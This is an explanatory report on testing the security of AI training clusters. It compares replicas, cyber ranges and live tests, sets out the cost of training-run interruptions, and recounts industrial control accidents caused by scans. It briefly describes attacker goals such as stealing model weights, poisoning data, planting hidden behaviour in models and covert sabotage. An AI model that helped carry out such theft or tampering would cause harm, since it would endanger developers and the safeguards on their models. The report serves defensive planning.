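# Replica Environments, Cyber Ranges and Live Clusters for Testing AI Developers' Security

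## Training clusters, security tests and the places a test can run

AI developers train their largest models on training clusters, which consist of thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators, and the network, storage, scheduling software and access systems that make them work as one machine. A training run is one continuous job on such a cluster, often lasting weeks or months. It produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights has the model.

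A developer that wants to know whether attackers could steal or alter its weights can ask testers to try. The testers may attack the live system, which is the cluster in real use (also called production), or a replica, which is any copy made for testing. An attack on a replica cannot hurt the training run, but the replica will differ from the live system in its configuration, how staff behave around it and how closely anyone monitors it. These differences tend to grow as engineers change the live system, a process known as drift. Testing the live system avoids most of these differences but puts an expensive training run at risk.

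### The parts of a training cluster

A training cluster is a type of high-performance computing system, which scientists also use for large simulations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes these systems as fundamental infrastructure for large-scale AI training (quoted in Livesay, 2025, *NIST draft recommends cybersecurity controls for 'high-performance computing systems'*). NIST's guide *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. Most of the systems it describes serve many groups of users at once. A frontier developer may have a cluster to itself, which removes the risk of one tenant spying on another but puts far more value in one place.

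The computing zone consists of servers, called nodes, and a large system has tens of thousands of them. In an AI cluster the nodes carry accelerators, usually graphics processors. Each accelerator, network card and switch runs its own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. An attacker who alters firmware works below the operating system, where ordinary security tools detect little. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) notes that few companies make this hardware, so buyers have little leverage over its security. Current accelerators also do not fully protect the weights they hold in memory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, says that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted part of the host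 server's processor, and that commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

A very fast internal network connects the nodes. One node can often read and write another's memory directly, without involving the operating system. This saves time, but Guo and colleagues point out that the operating system's protections then no longer apply. Office networks concentrate their defences at the boundary, where traffic enters and leaves, but most traffic in a training cluster never crosses the boundary, and there is too much of it to inspect in transit.

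Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a run's state used to restart it after a fault. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at the time it was saved, so a thief who copies one has a copy of the model from that point in training. The file systems that hold checkpoints rely on the connected machines to enforce permissions, so a rogue machine that connects gains control of everything stored there.

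In the management zone, a scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes decides which job runs on which nodes. It acts on behalf of users and, like the tools that configure the nodes, has high privileges. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. An intruder who takes over these systems can spread across the cluster quickly. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may amount to administrator rights on all of them.

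Users connect through the access zone, the only part directly connected to outside networks. Login servers check who they are, and an identity system records what each account may do. Machines that move bulk data in and out often have no conventional firewall, because it would slow them down. Servers collect logs from the whole system and raise alerts, but the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that monitoring methods from office computing can keep up with the volume of data in an AI cluster.

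The staff include researchers who submit jobs, administrators with wide privileges, technicians who handle the hardware, and defenders who watch for attacks and respond to them. Any of the first three groups could misuse their access or have it stolen by an outsider. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting and would require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

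### What an attacker could want

Security specialists sort harm to a system into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a training cluster, these mean theft, tampering and disruption.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate of half a cent or less for generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a trained model. A thief can also remove the model's safety training. Some attackers would settle for the methods behind the model, which may fit in a few lines of code.

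Tampering covers poisoned training data, altered checkpoints and hidden behaviour planted in the model. In a talk on data-centre security, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described covert sabotage that gradually makes a model underperform, wasting the developer's resources before anyone suspects a cause. Disruption is a cruder attack that stops the training run or destroys what it needs to continue. Developers will notice a stopped run, but theft is harder to notice because it leaves the original weights in place.

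How much protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the attacker a system can likely withstand, and listed measures for each. Each list includes the measures from the levels below, and higher levels call for more demanding testing.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
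| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | External reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Continuous penetration tests, including of buildings; an elite outside red team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Automated and manual attempts to extract the weights; testers who know how intelligence agencies work |
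| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

RAND built the lists from interviews with security and AI experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Each list is therefore an informed guess about which measures are enough, and one of the few ways to check it is to have skilled testers attack a developer that has implemented them all. RAND has since added a parallel scale for protecting research methods, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls the original levels "weight security levels".

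Developers do not publish which security level (SL) they have reached. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that. A 2026 blog essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

### Scans, penetration tests and red team exercises

A vulnerability scan automatically identifies the software on each machine and compares it with a database of known flaws. Scans are quick and cover many machines, so they suit a cluster with thousands of similar nodes. They also raise many false alarms, and they rate each flaw separately. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) cautions that several low-risk flaws can together create a serious risk, which a scanner will miss.

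In a penetration test, testers exploit the flaws. They might use an outdated login server to gain a foothold, find a password in a script there, and use it to reach the scheduler. Success proves that the flaws are real and can be used together. The same guide warns that such tests can damage systems or make them unavailable, and that skilled testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

In a red team exercise, a group of testers called the red team act as attackers. They start with a goal, such as "obtain a checkpoint", and have to find their own way to reach it. Usually a few senior managers know about the exercise and the defenders do not, which Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing. This gives a better picture of everyday security, because nobody is on special alert. It is a poor way to compile a list of flaws, since the team normally takes the easiest way in and ignores the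 rest, and it is slow, because the testers have to stay hidden. To save time or avoid harm, the organisation may give the team some access at the start, such as an ordinary employee's account. The exercise then doesn't test whether an outsider could have gained that access.

### Five places to run a test

Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer into revealing a login credential that lets its holder submit training jobs. RAND lists this kind of trickery among 38 ways to gain access to model weights. A developer could study what happens next in any of five places.

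A staging environment is a replica where engineers try out changes before making them on the live system. Here the testers would use a dummy account with the engineer's permissions. They could learn whether a new access rule blocks a login from an unfamiliar laptop, but not much about the defenders, who have little reason to watch a system that holds nothing of value.

A digital twin is a software model of one particular system, kept up to date with data from that system. A twin of a training cluster might record every account, permission and network connection. Testers could then trace every machine that a stolen credential gives access to, directly or through other accounts, without logging in to any of them. But they would miss a bug in the login software unless somebody had put it into the model.

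A cyber range is an isolated network built to be attacked and then reset. There, the credential opens a working copy of the login server, scheduler and storage. The testers can seize administrator rights, copy a fake checkpoint, wipe the storage, restore everything and start again by another route. A testbed is a replica that includes real physical equipment, perhaps one rack of accelerators with their switches and management controllers. It suits attacks on hardware. For example, testers can check whether a job submitted with the credential can overwrite an accelerator's firmware and whether the change survives a reinstallation, while risking only that one card.

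These categories overlap in practice. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* allows for ranges that mix real and virtual components. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) offers one where users can build digital twins of energy systems and connect them to physical devices, according to NREL (2022).

In a live test, the red team uses a real engineer's credential on the cluster itself, where it encounters permissions that have accumulated over years, old copies of files, and defenders who have other work to do. The test still stops short of a real attack. A careful team would copy a harmless marker file from the checkpoint storage instead of the weights, and would not interfere with the running job.

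### Why successes carry over more easily than failures

Suppose the red team on the cyber range reaches the fake checkpoint in three steps: the stolen credential, a flaw in the scheduler and a badly set storage permission. The attack would also work on the live cluster if those three components match. The developer can check the scheduler's version and the storage permission, perhaps within an hour. Other differences between the range and the cluster don't matter for this attack, even if the range has no accelerators.

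If the team fails, the developer would like to conclude that the live cluster is safe from the same attackers. That follows only if the range included every route open to them on the live cluster, the team tried them all, and the live cluster's defences on those routes are at least as strong as the range's. One missing route is enough to invalidate that conclusion, whereas a successful attack only has to establish that a route exists.

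Suppose, for illustration, that each of RAND's 38 attack routes has a 98% chance of being the same on the replica as on the live system, independently of the others. An attack that combined three of them would carry over to the live system with probability 0.98³, or about 94%, but the chance that all 38 match is 0.98³⁸, or about 46%. The real match is probably worse, because replicas leave out whole categories of attack, such as bribing a technician. Engineers also copy the parts of the system they know about, while RAND's list includes things people tend to forget, such as spare, less secure copies of sensitive data. Thiergart mentioned in 2025 that researchers' laptops still sometimes held model weights.

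Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the live system in the respects that matter to the test. A replica needs only modest fidelity for a successful attack to be good evidence about the live system, but very high fidelity for a failed one. NIST's guide notes that test and production environments usually differ, and that testers who use a test environment can miss vulnerabilities. A replica can also have weaknesses that the live system lacks, such as an old password or an unpatched server. Attacks that succeed because of these weaknesses mean nothing for the live system, but the developer can identify such false successes by checking the few components involved.

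A failed attack on the live cluster is stronger evidence of security than a failed attack on a replica, because the result doesn't depend on how accurate the replica is. The evidence is still incomplete, because testers have only a few weeks and are told not to break anything. Scarfone and colleagues observe that real attackers don't accept either limit.

### Flaws, detection and recovery

A test can check whether a flaw exists, whether the defenders notice someone using it, or whether the organisation recovers afterwards. The results can differ, and a replica that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

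Whether a flaw exists depends mostly on software, hardware and settings, all of which engineers can copy. For example, a staging environment that runs the same version of the scheduler as the live cluster is enough to test for a flaw in the scheduler.

Detection depends on people and on background noise, because the stolen credential produces a login that looks like the engineer's, and someone has to spot it among thousands of genuine ones. Testers can use a range to check whether the software raises an alert, but they need the real team on a real shift to find out whether a tired analyst acts on it at night. Defenders also have to act quickly, because no one can recall stolen weights. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second, so defenders who notice the next morning are too late to prevent the theft.

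Recovery matters most after tampering or disruption. The staff must replace the stolen credentials, reinstall any firmware they no longer trust, pick a checkpoint that predates the intrusion and restart the run. They can rehearse and time these steps on a replica, but it cannot reproduce the pressure on a manager who must decide, with little evidence, whether to halt a run while every idle hour costs money. The Foundation for American Innovation names lost computing time as a complication in this decision. It also advises developers to plan for intruders who stay hidden for a long time. If an intruder arrived before the oldest checkpoint the developer has kept, the developer has no clean copy to restore.

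## Llama 3's training run and the cost of an interruption

Training runs already stop several times a day for reasons unrelated to security testing, and a few developers have published how often this happens and how much time they lose. A common objection to testing a live cluster is that an accident could stop an expensive training run, and one can use these figures to estimate what that would cost.

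### How often training runs stop

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 accelerators. Over a 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Operators planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change a dataset, and the other 419 were unexpected.

Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty accelerators caused 148 stops, and faults in the accelerators' main memory caused another 72. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35.

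A single broken accelerator can halt the whole run because training is synchronous. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators must then combine these adjustments, called gradients, before any of them can start the next step.

Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training. It therefore lost under 130 hours, an average of at most 17 minutes per interruption. Automated systems handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

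Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) states that a cluster's average time between failures is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips. Llama 3's run had one unexpected stop per 2,100 accelerator-days, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with the same failure rate would stop about every 30 minutes. The failure rate seems fairly stable across cluster sizes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of only 504 accelerators, or one per 1,600 accelerator-days. Several developers are now building clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software for training.

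Meta has since trained at that size. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 8 for training, or 44% of the time. They divided the cluster into groups of several thousand accelerators and restarted only the group with the fault while the others kept training. This cut the delay to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

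Other developers have also made recovery faster. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok kept a few spare machines running so that it could replace faulty ones at once. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that hardware failures interrupted its training run several times an hour. Its system dropped the affected chips and continued with the rest, losing tens of seconds each time. Waiting for healthy machines had previously taken ten minutes or more.

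| Training run | Accelerators | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | One every 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, in Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | Not given for the whole run | Up to 97% |
| Google, in *Gemini 2.5* | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, in Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
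| Meta, in Salpekar and colleagues | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44%, raised to 80% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Google's 93% is the share of time its chips spent computing, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats made while engineers debugged the model. Without the repeats, the figure would be about 89%. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) nevertheless gives 93% as the run's "goodput", Google's term for the rate of effective training progress.

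### How checkpoints limit the loss

A checkpoint contains the weights, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them, and the current position in the training data. After a failure, the system replaces the faulty machine, reconnects the accelerators, loads the last checkpoint and repeats any training steps completed after it was saved. Some of this work takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

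Frequent checkpoints waste time because training pauses briefly for each one, while infrequent checkpoints mean more lost work after a failure. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, work out the best compromise. They write the time lost per failure as

(T_f / T_c) × T_s + T_c / 2 + T_r

where T_f is the average time between failures, T_c the interval between checkpoints, T_s the pause for each save and T_r the time needed to recover. The first term adds up all the pauses between one failure and the next. The second is the work done since the last checkpoint. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval's work.

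A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

T_c = √(2 × T_f × T_s)

J. W. Young first derived this formula in 1974. With one failure an hour, the best interval between checkpoints is 7.7 minutes if saving each one pauses training for 30 seconds, and 1.4 minutes if the pause is one second.

Many developers save less often than this. Wan and colleagues cite typical intervals of 30 minutes or 100 training steps, and Salpekar and colleagues save every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. ByteDance's system can save after every step because it makes copies in the background and pauses training for 0.04 seconds or less.

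Operators who plan a stop can save a checkpoint just beforehand and lose only the recovery time. A red team can get the same benefit by agreeing with the operators on when to take a risky step.

### The price of one crash

The cost of the idle accelerators after an unplanned stop is

accelerators × hourly price × (half the checkpoint interval + restart time)

For illustration, suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 30 minutes to restart. A crash would lose an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time, so it would cost 100,000 × $3 × 0.75 hours, or $225,000. A full-day outage would cost $7.2 million.

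Three dollars an hour is still a reasonable price for an H100, the NVIDIA accelerator that Meta used for Llama 3. Buyers were paying $2.74 in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Newer accelerators cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. Prices for new hardware have also been rising. The median price for a group of recent models went from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

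The next table applies these prices to 100,000 accelerators. The third and fourth rows use Meta's restart time, and the third also uses Meta's checkpoint interval. All other times are illustrative.

| Event | Hourly price | Time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a 30-minute interval and a 30-minute restart | $3 | 45 minutes | $225,000 |
| The same crash on B200s | $9.52 | 45 minutes | $714,000 |
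| Crash with a 33-minute interval and a 10-minute restart | $9.52 | 27 minutes | $423,000 |
| Planned stop just after a save, with a 10-minute restart | $9.52 | 10 minutes | $159,000 |
| Outage of a full day | $3 | 24 hours | $7.2 million |
| Outage of a full day on B200s | $9.52 | 24 hours | $22.8 million |

Rental prices show what the accelerators could have earned elsewhere. A developer that owns its cluster may count only energy and wear on its hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the cost of training runs this way. On that basis, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run known by July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. The time lost is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on price. Forty-five minutes is 0.035% of a 90-day run, and a full day is 1.1%.

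### Are live tests too expensive?

The objection would be weak if the worst outcome were a clean stop. A run that fails every 18 to 30 minutes fails 48 to 80 times a day. If a red team worked on such a cluster for six weeks and caused one crash a week, its six crashes would add to at least 2,000 others. Together, the six would waste 4.5 hours of training, or about $4.3 million at the B200 price. That is expensive for a security test, but it would hardly affect the run.

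Developers also stop training jobs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months across all of ByteDance's language-model training jobs, mostly to improve code or try new settings. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test a tool that identifies the faulty server when a job hangs. The tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

But the Meta engineers did this on dozens of jobs that used only hundreds of accelerators each. Google DeepMind was similarly cautious in its chaos engineering, which tests a system's resilience by simulating failures. It ran experiments on thousands of real chips and simulated the failures that a cluster of a million or more would suffer. Neither example shows a developer willing to disrupt its most valuable training run for a test.

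Fast recovery also depends on the failure being small. ByteDance keeps four spare machines for a job that uses 1,024, because that is enough 99% of the time. An accident that disabled the scheduler, or hundreds of machines at once, would exhaust the spares. Some systems recover quickly by copying the model's state from healthy machines, but after a complete shutdown they must load it from storage. A sudden stop can also strain the power supply. Meta found that when all of Llama 3's accelerators stopped or started together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

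Long outages therefore matter more than ordinary crashes, even if they are unlikely. At the B200 price, a 5% chance of losing a day has an expected cost of $1.1 million, more than one crash that is certain to happen would cost. A developer planning a live test would do well to put most of its effort into preventing the few accidents that could take a day or longer to fix.

### Harms that the formula leaves out

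The formula assumes that everyone notices the failure at once and that the last checkpoint is good. Neither is true of silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without any error signal. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), it usually comes from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions. It is rare on any one machine but common on a large cluster. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two.

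Because accelerators share their gradients, one faulty accelerator can corrupt the weights on all of them. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) deliberately introduced such faults into small models. Some looked like harmless numerical noise, while others caused sudden jumps in the model's error rate or lasting changes to its weights. Repeating the latest training step could limit the damage if the software detected the fault in time.

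Finding the source of an interruption can take much longer than restarting the run. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the only sign was that 32 parameters out of two trillion had suddenly become enormous. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the machines behind one fault, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of such cases at the company.

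Google has made this faster by immediately repeating any step that looks suspicious and comparing the results from each chip. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed a real hardware fault. This method works because a faulty chip gives a different answer from a healthy one. It would not catch training data or a checkpoint that a red team had accidentally altered, because the original step and the repeat would both use the altered files.

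If a tester's script changes part of a dataset and nobody notices for a week, the developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat a week's training. On 100,000 B200s, that costs about $160 million, more than 200 times the cost of a crash. This risk is a good reason to keep testers from writing to real training data and checkpoints, and to record a digital fingerprint of these files before the test so that staff can check them afterwards.

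The developer can go back a week only if it has kept a checkpoint that old. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one, because the system may save a corrupted copy before the fault is detected. They also calculate that slow detection calls for longer intervals between checkpoints. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) disagrees, and finds that Young's formula for the interval remains approximately right however late the error is detected. The dispute matters little for a security test, because the delay could be days or weeks and recovery depends on how far back the good copies go. Storage limits how many checkpoints the developer can keep, since each can take up terabytes.

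A red team can also damage checkpoints directly, for example by filling the storage system so that the next save fails. If the latest good checkpoint is ten hours old when the run crashes, the developer loses ten hours of work plus the time it takes to restart.

Defenders can also cause harm by responding correctly. Suppose they notice the red team using a stolen credential and revoke it, along with others they suspect. If the training job needs one of those credentials to read its data or request a replacement machine, the next routine failure becomes an outage that lasts until somebody issues new ones. A six-hour outage would cost $5.7 million at the B200 price. The risk is smaller if someone who knows about the test can quickly tell the defenders which actions are part of it.

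Even a harmless test can make other problems harder to diagnose. Wan and colleagues observe that when a job fails just after a code change, engineers struggle to tell whether the code or the hardware is at fault. A red team's test adds another possible cause, so the team needs to keep an exact log of what it did and when. Small side effects are easy to miss. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool once released a lock on the accelerators' clock speed, and training unexpectedly slowed. Routine scans have caused worse accidents in industrial plants.

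Finally, a long outage can delay a model's release. The formula includes idle accelerators but not lost revenue or the staff and later training stages that have to wait. These omitted losses could be large for a company such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Slack in the schedule would probably absorb a delay of an hour or two.

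### Cheaper times and places to test

A disruptive step interferes least with training when the run has already stopped. ByteDance holds back code changes that can wait and applies them at the next failure, which avoids a separate interruption. A red team could do the same with a step that might crash the job. On the largest clusters it would rarely wait more than an hour, but it would have only a few minutes to act. That may be enough time to try one exploit, but not to see how far an intruder could get over several days.

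Maintenance windows are longer and easier to plan around. Meta stopped Llama 3's run about once a day for upgrades, and *TrainMover* (2024) lists urgent security patches and firmware updates among the reasons for planned stops. These windows suit tests of firmware and management controllers, because such tests might crash a machine that is in use. They are a poor time to test detection, because staff expect reboots and administrator logins during maintenance, so their response to an intruder then is weak evidence of how they would respond at other times.

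Testers can do much more between runs. They can take over the scheduler or shut down the storage system without destroying any training progress, although idle accelerators cost money if the test delays the next run. A new cluster offers a similar opportunity before it opens to all its users. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training that began on a cluster at this stage, during the same period as maintenance and performance tests. But an empty cluster has no valuable checkpoints to protect, and a new one has few of the forgotten accounts and excessive permissions that build up over time. Tests on either also can't show whether staff would dare to stop a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

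Operators can instead drain a few nodes, letting their current work finish and assigning them no more. At the B200 price, eight machines with eight accelerators each cost about $610 an hour. Some machines may already be idle. When ByteDance suspects a fault, it saves time by removing a whole group of machines, typically eight, even though usually only one or two are faulty. Google also set aside some hardware for standby and maintenance when it trained its first Gemini models.

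Drained nodes are good for testing whether a malicious job can escape its restrictions or alter an accelerator's firmware. But if they still share a network, storage and scheduler with the live run, an attack can spread to that run. Guo and colleagues warned that administrator rights on one node may amount to rights on all. Operators can keep the run safe by cutting the shared connections, but then testers can't learn whether an intruder would reach it.

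Developers can also run security tests on their many smaller jobs. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, basic research and generating data. Crashing an experiment does little harm, and the experiment may use the same login servers and accounts as the main run. Such a test misses any extra protection around the most valuable model and any problems that appear only at full scale.

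Some tests cause little disruption even while the main run continues. In the theft test described earlier, a red team uses an engineer's credential to copy a marker file out of the checkpoint storage, and it doesn't have to stop a job or change a checkpoint. Its searches could still slow down the storage system, or the defenders could overreact. Theft is therefore much safer to test on a live cluster than tampering or disruption, because testers can't finish those attacks without causing some of the harm they are supposed to prevent.

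## Control systems damaged by tests on live plants

Industrial control systems are computers that run physical equipment such as pipelines, furnaces and robots. Testers have sometimes accidentally stopped or damaged this equipment by sending network traffic that an office computer would have handled easily. These accidents matter to AI developers because data centres use similar controllers for cooling and power.

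### A robotic arm, a chip factory and a gas pipeline

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a short guide from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes three such accidents. Two of them began with a ping sweep, in which a computer sends a brief message to every address on a network and notes which ones answer. A ping sweep quickly lists the machines on a network without trying to log in to them or change anything.

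In one case, somebody ran a ping sweep on a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller had been in standby, started moving during the sweep and swung through 180 degrees. A person in the room happened to be out of reach.

At a chip factory, a network sweep meant only to inventory connected machines froze a system that controlled chip production. The factory lost $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut.

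In the last case, a gas utility hired a security firm to run a penetration test on its office network, and the testers carelessly strayed into a section directly connected to the pipeline control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

### Why the controllers failed

Much industrial equipment depends on programmable logic controllers. These are small, rugged computers that read sensors and operate motors, valves or heaters, often many times a second. Duggan gives several general reasons why such devices fail when scanned, but doesn't trace the exact fault behind each accident.

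One reason is that plants keep controllers much longer than offices keep computers, so the processors are often generations out of date and easy to overload. Plant networks can also be so old and slow that a scan overloads them. Another reason is that each controller does a narrow job and normally receives only a few kinds of message, so programming mistakes can go unnoticed for years until a scanner sends it something unusual. According to Duggan, the software that handles network traffic is especially prone to this.

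CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found specific examples when it tested the kinds of controller it used. Lüders (2007), in *Control Systems Under Attack !?*, reported that one device crashed on receiving packets that broke internet standards. Built-in web servers crashed when the requested address was too long, and file-transfer servers crashed on very long commands. In another test, the software for Modbus, a common industrial protocol, crashed when testers merely scanned the port it used. (A port is a numbered entry point for one type of connection.)

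A crash also does more harm in a plant than in an office. Staff can usually restart an office computer with little disruption, but a frozen controller leaves its equipment without instructions, and the effect depends on what the equipment was doing. Even a planned restart can be dangerous. NASA once applied a security patch to a component that controlled a large engineering oven. The patch and reboot stopped the oven from running properly, which caused a fire that destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

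NIST's current *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), includes that case. It also describes an emergency shutdown at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia in 2008. Someone installed a software update on a single Windows computer, and when the computer rebooted, it reset data on the control system. The plant's safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water level, and the plant shut down for 48 hours. Neither accident involved a security test, but a tester who crashes or restarts a machine could set off the same chain of events.

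### Sandia's alternatives to scanning

Duggan proposed replacing each step of an ordinary penetration test with something safer.

| What testers need to know | Usual method | Safer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the address tables on switches and routers; follow the cables; listen to existing traffic |
| Which services each machine offers | Port scan | Run a command on the machine that lists its open ports; scan a duplicate or test system |
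| Which known flaws those services have | Vulnerability scan | Read the software version locally and look it up in a public database of flaws; scan a duplicate or test system |

None of these methods sends test traffic to the live equipment. Duggan expected them to yield most, and perhaps all, of the same information. This seems right for taking an inventory, though listening will miss a device that stays silent. It is less convincing for finding flaws, because testers can use a version number to look up only flaws that have already been published. To find new ones, they have to send a controller unexpected input, which Duggan recommended doing on test equipment.

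The guide also requires plant operators to know when a test is under way and to be ready to fix problems. If the plant can run under manual control, people who know how to run it that way must be present. The test therefore can't surprise everyone, but a company could still keep it secret from its security analysts, provided the operators know about it and can stop it. The test would then show whether the analysts notice an intruder, but not whether an operator would have noticed first.

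These precautions would not have protected the gas utility, because its testers did not set out to test a control system. Duggan prefers to separate control networks from office networks completely. According to the guide, this is often impractical because managers need plant data almost immediately, so it recommends ways to exchange data without a direct connection. Anyone planning to test an office network therefore has to find out beforehand what else is connected to it.

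### What current guidance allows on live systems

Stouffer and colleagues use the term operational technology, which covers building automation and door-access systems as well as industrial plant. They accept penetration tests that will not harm the live system, and scans if the organisation has first tried the scanning tool offline.

The guide advises nearly as much caution with defensive tools. Even listening to traffic can slow the network, because the usual method is to have a switch copy its traffic to a monitoring device. Monitoring software installed on a controller uses some of the controller's limited memory and processing power. The guide therefore recommends extensive trials in a test environment. Staff should then install a network sensor on the live network in a learning mode and adjust it using real traffic, because the test environment cannot show what normal traffic looks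 like. The guide also suggests trying antivirus software on a backup operator console before installing it on the main one.

Weapons and ships contain controllers too. Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide for Cyber Assessment of Industrial Control Systems Field Devices*, written for the US Department of Defense, warns that routine test procedures can have unsafe effects on them, but acknowledges that tests on deployed equipment are often required. The guide therefore has assessors first research a device's known weaknesses, rank them, and attack a standalone unit in a laboratory. They then list the ways a live test could cause damage, so that the team testing the ship or vehicle knows what to avoid. If money is short, the guide allows assessors to skip the laboratory and rely on published research and risk scores, which would leave the live test with less protection.

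*CIP-010-5*, a binding standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American power grid, requires companies to assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. They can do this on paper, but the most critical systems also need an active assessment at least every 36 months. Companies can carry out the active assessment in a test environment that minimises differences from the live system, or on the live system in a way that minimises harm. If they use a test environment, they must list the remaining differences and explain how they accounted for them. New equipment on these critical systems generally needs an active assessment before it goes into use, when a crash would matter less.

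According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the US energy regulator approved eleven revised standards in March 2026, to take effect in 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) names CIP-010 as one of the two standards whose changes will affect companies' operations most. The older version, quoted in myctrl.tools' *CIP-010-4 3.2.1*, calls for a test that "models the baseline configuration" of the live system. The new wording appears stricter, because a test environment could match the recorded baseline and still differ from the live system in unrecorded ways.

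The list of differences helps a company interpret a failed attack, because it shows which routes the test could not have covered. If the test environment lacked remote maintenance connections, for example, the company knows it still has to check those. But the list can include only the differences that the company's engineers have noticed, and a company can comply with the rule for years without testing its live system.

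### How often do tests cause damage?

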